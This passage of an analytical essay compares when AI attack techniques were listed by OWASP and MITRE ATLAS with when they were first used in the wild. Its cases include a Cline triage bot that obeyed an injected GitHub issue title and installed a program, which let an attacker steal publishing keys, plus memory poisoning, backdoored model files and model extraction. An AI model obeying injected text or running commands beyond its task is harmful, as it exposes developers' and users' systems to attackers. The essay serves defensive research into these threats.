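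The best-documented success came a month later. Cline is a popular AI coding assistant, and on 21 December 2025 its developers set up a bot, running on the AI model Claude, to sort the problem reports that users post on GitHub. The bot's instructions included the title of each report, which anyone could write. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructs what followed:

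1. On 1 January 2026 Adnan Khan, a security researcher, privately warned Cline about the flaw. He wrote three more times and got no answer.
2. Khan had tested the attack in a public copy of Cline's code. Somebody else found it there and on 28 January posted a report whose title told the bot to install a program.
3. The bot obeyed. The attacker then stole the keys that Cline used to publish its software.
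4. On 9 February Khan published his findings, and Cline fixed the flaw about 30 minutes later.
5. On 17 February the attacker used a stolen key to publish an altered version of Cline. For eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent they had not asked for.

The attacker left Cline's main program unchanged and installed no malware. Bargury thinks the evidence fits a security researcher showing off rather than a criminal campaign, though nobody has identified the attacker. His company, Zenity, sells protection against such attacks and would benefit from making this one sound worse, so his milder reading is somewhat more credible. The attack still meets the test for a real use, because neither Cline nor its users had agreed to it, and another attacker could have installed something worse. The attack came 30 months after OWASP's listing.

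The Cline case also shows that an early listing helps a company only if the company acts on it. Prompt injection had been at the top of OWASP's list for more than two years when Cline's developers let the bot read text from strangers and run commands. The repair took half an hour, but it came 39 days after Khan's first warning and did not stop the attacker from using a key stolen earlier.

Several groups have now searched the web for such attempts, so it is clearer how common they are. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the first large-scale searches, which examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. About 70% were in parts of a page that a human visitor never sees, such as comments in its code. In 5,200 experiments on 13 models, the models seldom obeyed the injections. The highest rate was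 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Keeping the page's structure lowered the rate because the model could better tell what kind of text it was reading.

These figures imply that about one page in 100,000 contains an injection. An agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one roughly every 100 days and, at the 8% rate, follow one every three and a half years. A company with 10,000 such agents would have about eight followed injections a day. Most would be harmless, because many injections contain only instructions for bots to go away or to praise a website. But agents do not choose pages at random, and an attacker targeting a particular victim would put the injection where that victim's agent was likely to look.

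Google reported similar findings in April 2026 after searching monthly archives of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of these attacks, had a model judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to win recommendations, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments by individual website owners. They did not find significant numbers of attacks using the better methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the increase could be a handful of cases or hundreds.

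Security companies have found worse examples. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes attempts at fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. Forcepoint interprets repeated templates as a sign that some of these pages probably came from people using shared tools. However, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

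### Poisoning an agent's memory

Many AI assistants store facts about their users between conversations. An attacker who gets false information into that store can influence answers weeks later. Researchers demonstrated this attack on a commercial chatbot in 2024, and MITRE added it to ATLAS in September 2025.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were already planting instructions in the memory of people's AI assistants. Many websites have a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's own assistant with a request typed in. Some of these requests also told the assistant to remember the website as a trusted source or to recommend the company in future. Over 60 days of checking links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, including one that sold security, in more than a dozen industries.

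If the first use was among these, it came at most five months after MITRE's listing. The lead time may be shorter, or zero, because Microsoft traced the prompts to free tools already written and marketed for the purpose.

There is strong evidence that companies tried this, but much weaker evidence that it worked. Microsoft found the links but does not report how many people clicked them or whose assistant changed its recommendations. Its example of an executive who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Microsoft also says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases nobody could reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

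It is also debatable whether these companies are attackers. Microsoft describes them as legitimate businesses and "not hackers or scammers", and compares the method with adware. The method counts here as a real use because users had not agreed to it. MITRE, however, reserves its "realized" label for techniques that a "threat actor" has used, which may be why it still labelled memory poisoning "demonstrated" in July 2026. An independent guide called *MITRE ATLAS* lists the technique as "confirmed in-the-wild" by Microsoft without mentioning who was using it.

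An entry in the OECD's incident database, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), also distorted the numbers. Its AI-written summary gives "over 50 companies", but Microsoft counted 31. The summary seems to have confused prompts with companies, overstating the number by more than 60%. A ranking that used such summaries without checking them would repeat the error.

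### Compromised models

Most companies download a large model rather than train one from scratch, which gives an attacker the chance to tamper with it first. Researchers showed in 2017 that they could give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. MITRE (2021) added a case study that October on backdoors in models in mobile apps.

Attackers later took a simpler route and put malicious code in model files. One common file format for models can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. In February 2024 the software security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. At least one opened a connection that let an outsider control the victim's machine. JFrog suspected that researchers had made that one, but it connected to a real server, so it was more than a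 harmless test.

The lead time was therefore at least 28 months, though the attack that arrived differed somewhat from the one researchers had studied. The infected file is ordinary malware, and the model inside it can work normally. There is no publicly known case of a criminal planting a backdoor in a model's learned behaviour and using it against a company that downloaded the model. Such a case would be hard to detect, since the model acts normally until the trigger appears. Scanning downloads for hidden code would have prepared a company that read the early entries, but testing only how its models behaved would not.

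### Copying a model through its interface

Sceptics also made forecasts, and the one that has fared worst was about model extraction. Researchers copied commercial models by querying them as early as 2016, and one of the first case studies in the 2020 matrix involved a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter. In 2023, Raff and colleagues judged this kind of theft unrealistic, using a translation service as their main example.

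In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that a Chinese competitor, DeepSeek, had trained a model on answers from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing the same on a far larger scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, so a single account would not look very different from a busy customer's.

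These are accusations by companies with a commercial interest in restricting their competitors, and outsiders can't check the account records. The accused companies may also see the copying as a breach of contract at most. But the method fits the ATLAS description of model extraction. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat data, reproduces that description.

Raff and colleagues did not foresee that the target would change. A language model can translate, write code and solve mathematical problems, so a single campaign can collect material for all of these. The copier also doesn't need an exact replica, since even a partial imitation may save months of work. MITRE did not fully anticipate the motive. Its ATLAS entry describes a copied model mainly as a resource for preparing a further attack, as with the spam filter, whereas the accused companies apparently wanted a better product.

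### Attacks that have hardly appeared

The sceptics' narrower forecast, about adversarial examples computed from gradients, has been much more accurate. Researchers described these examples for deep neural networks in 2013, and thousands of papers had covered them before Microsoft and MITRE published their matrix. In July 2026 MITRE still had recorded no malicious use of any of the usual optimisation methods. But spammers and phishers were practising evasion in the broad sense, by changing words and images to get past filters, long before anyone listed the technique.

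The doubt that Apruzzese and colleagues raised still applies, since an investigator who finds a strange image usually can't tell how someone made it. The lack of recorded cases therefore doesn't rule out some use. It does make common use less likely, because criminals tend to share and sell tools that work, and investigators would probably have found the tools even if they misread the images.

There are even fewer recorded cases of attackers recovering training data. Researchers showed in 2016 that they could often work out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data, and later got language models to repeat passages they had memorised. MITRE rates the first attack as only "feasible", and its usefulness to criminals is doubtful. Learning that a patient's file helped to train a hospital's model may reveal that the patient had a certain disease, but a thief can get many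 more medical records, with names attached, from a badly secured database. Victims would also rarely notice an attack, because the attacker only sends queries.

Training-data poisoning has happened, though it is sometimes grouped with the attacks that never came. Twitter users poisoned Tay in 2016, more than four years before the matrix appeared, and somebody fed altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal before the end of 2020. Nobody has confirmed a case of the version that now worries people most, in which an attacker plants text on the web that changes how a large language model behaves after training. Some researchers suspect a network of pro-Russian websites of trying this by publishing huge numbers of articles. Chatbots have repeated the network's claims, but many chatbots search the web while answering, so the repetition does not show that the articles changed the models.

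### The lead times together

| Attack | First demonstrated | First listed | First known real use | Quality of the evidence | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | September 2022 | August 2023 | September 2022 | Good, but a prank | None: listed 11 months late |
| Indirect prompt injection | Early 2023 | August 2023 | By August 2024 (attempts); January 2026 (success) | Good for attempts; one well-documented success | At most 12 months; 30 months |
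| Poisoning an agent's memory | 2024 | September 2025 | By February 2026 | Good for attempts, weak for effects | At most 5 months |
| Compromised models | 2017 | By October 2021 | By February 2024 | Fair; researchers may have made some | At least 28 months |
| Copying a model by querying it | 2016 | October 2020 | By January 2025 | Accusations by the companies copied | About 51 months |
| Training-data poisoning | By 2008 | October 2020 | March 2016 | Good for Tay; none for large language models | None: listed 4½ years late |
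| Gradient-computed adversarial examples | 2013 | October 2020 | None confirmed | Hard to recognise | Over 6 years so far |
| Recovering training data | 2016 | October 2020 | None confirmed | Hard to notice | Over 6 years so far |

Six of the eight attacks have appeared in some form. The company in the earlier example needed 12 months to build a defence, and the lists gave it enough warning of compromised models and model copying. For indirect prompt injection, they gave enough warning of the attack on Cline, but perhaps not of the first attempts. Memory poisoning appeared too soon after it was listed for the company to prepare. The other two attacks were already in use when the lists appeared, and they fit neither position well. An evidence-driven framework would have had grounds to list them immediately, and the anticipatory frameworks did not list them before they were used.

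The dates would change if the attacks were defined more narrowly. Counting only financially motivated crime would exclude the pranks, the job applicants, the scientists and probably Cline. The first known use of indirect prompt injection would then be the scam advertisement of December 2025, with a lead time of 28 months, and memory poisoning would have no known use.

### A fairer sample

These eight attacks are well known, some of them because they were later exploited, so six out of eight is not an estimate of how often listed attacks are exploited. Few people outside the field could name ten of the 101 techniques in ATLAS. Commentators will also remember the cases that support their view, such as prompt injection for those who favor early listing and adversarial examples for those who oppose it.

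A better measure would start with every technique that MITRE had listed without a known malicious use, and follow all of them:

share that arrived = entries that later reached "realized" / entries first labelled "feasible" or "demonstrated"

The share of entries that are "realized" at one moment doesn't show what became of attacks that were listed early. In the July 2026 count, that share was 57 out of 143, or 40%. But it includes techniques such as phishing that criminals were using long before MITRE added them. Some entries also come directly from investigations, so they have no lead time to measure. According to the guide *MITRE ATLAS*, MITRE identified seven new techniques in February 2026 while looking into OpenClaw.

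The data files are public, and MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, so anyone could compare the labels in successive files and date each change to within a month. MITRE has not published such a comparison. Cunningham and Dotter count the new techniques but not the old ones that moved up a level. The labels go back only to September 2025, so there are at most 15 months of history to compare.

Suppose that 60 entries were below "realized" at the start and six had reached it 15 months later. The share would be 10%. If the rate stayed the same, the share after five years would be

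1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

because five years contain four periods of 15 months. A low figure after such a short time would therefore be weak evidence against early listing. Nor would 34% be the chance that a given company suffers one of these attacks, which is what the company needs for deciding whether to pay for a defence. It would be the chance that somebody, somewhere, does.

A count based on MITRE's labels would also miss some attacks that had already happened. In July 2026, MITRE still labelled indirect prompt injection "demonstrated", five months after Bargury published his account of the Cline attack. Upgraded labels could mislead too, since MITRE might upgrade an entry because someone had reported an old crime.

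Researchers could get a longer history by ignoring the labels and dating the incidents themselves. The October 2021 release of ATLAS had 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 15 case studies, according to MITRE. Researchers could remove the techniques that came from ATT&CK, because attackers were already using them, and search for the first real use of each of the others. That would give five years of follow-up on a complete list that nobody had chosen with hindsight. To find out what the list had missed, they would also need to check whether ATLAS had covered each known attack in advance.

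### Ease, value and deployment

The value of AI systems only partly explains which attacks have occurred. People who favour early listing say that attacks come once systems are valuable enough. This fits model copying well, because running thousands of fraudulent accounts takes organisation and money, and a company would only do it for something worth a great deal. But fraud detectors and malware scanners have protected large sums for years, and nobody has confirmed a gradient-based attack on either.

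Wider deployment explains some of the timing. Attackers could not poison an assistant's memory before assistants had memory, and they reached Cline's bot 38 days after its developers switched it on. But deployment falls short as an explanation in the same way value does, because spam filters and facial recognition were widely used long before language models.

More of the cases fit the explanation that attackers choose easy methods. An attacker can write a prompt injection in plain English. The person who attacked Cline copied a researcher's wording and posted it 12 minutes after making a copy of Cline's code. Microsoft attributes the rapid spread of memory poisoning to tools that make it as easy as installing a plugin, and Khodayari and colleagues found that a few templates account for most of the injections on the web. Attackers put ordinary malware in model files and left learned backdoors,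 which are harder, to researchers. Gradient-based attacks usually require access to the model or a good copy of it, and a tool that works reliably against a complete system.

This favours the sceptics' account of how attackers choose, even though several of the attacks they doubted have since occurred. It also suggests a practical way to sort entries with no recorded use, by whether someone without special training could carry out the attack with a text editor or a free download. By that standard, indirect prompt injection looked likely to arrive as soon as developers connected models to email and the web. Ease alone does not make an attack likely, though. Testing whether a model has memorised somebody's record is fairly easy with the right software, but it seldom makes money.

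Eight cases are too few to separate the three explanations with any confidence, particularly because the factors involved tend to change together. Google expects more and better indirect injections because more capable AI systems are worth more to an attacker and because attackers are using AI agents to reduce their costs. The second reason could matter most for the attacks that have not yet appeared. If an agent can build and test a gradient-based tool on request, these attacks would no longer be hard for criminals, and their absence up to 2026 would be a poor basis for predicting later years.
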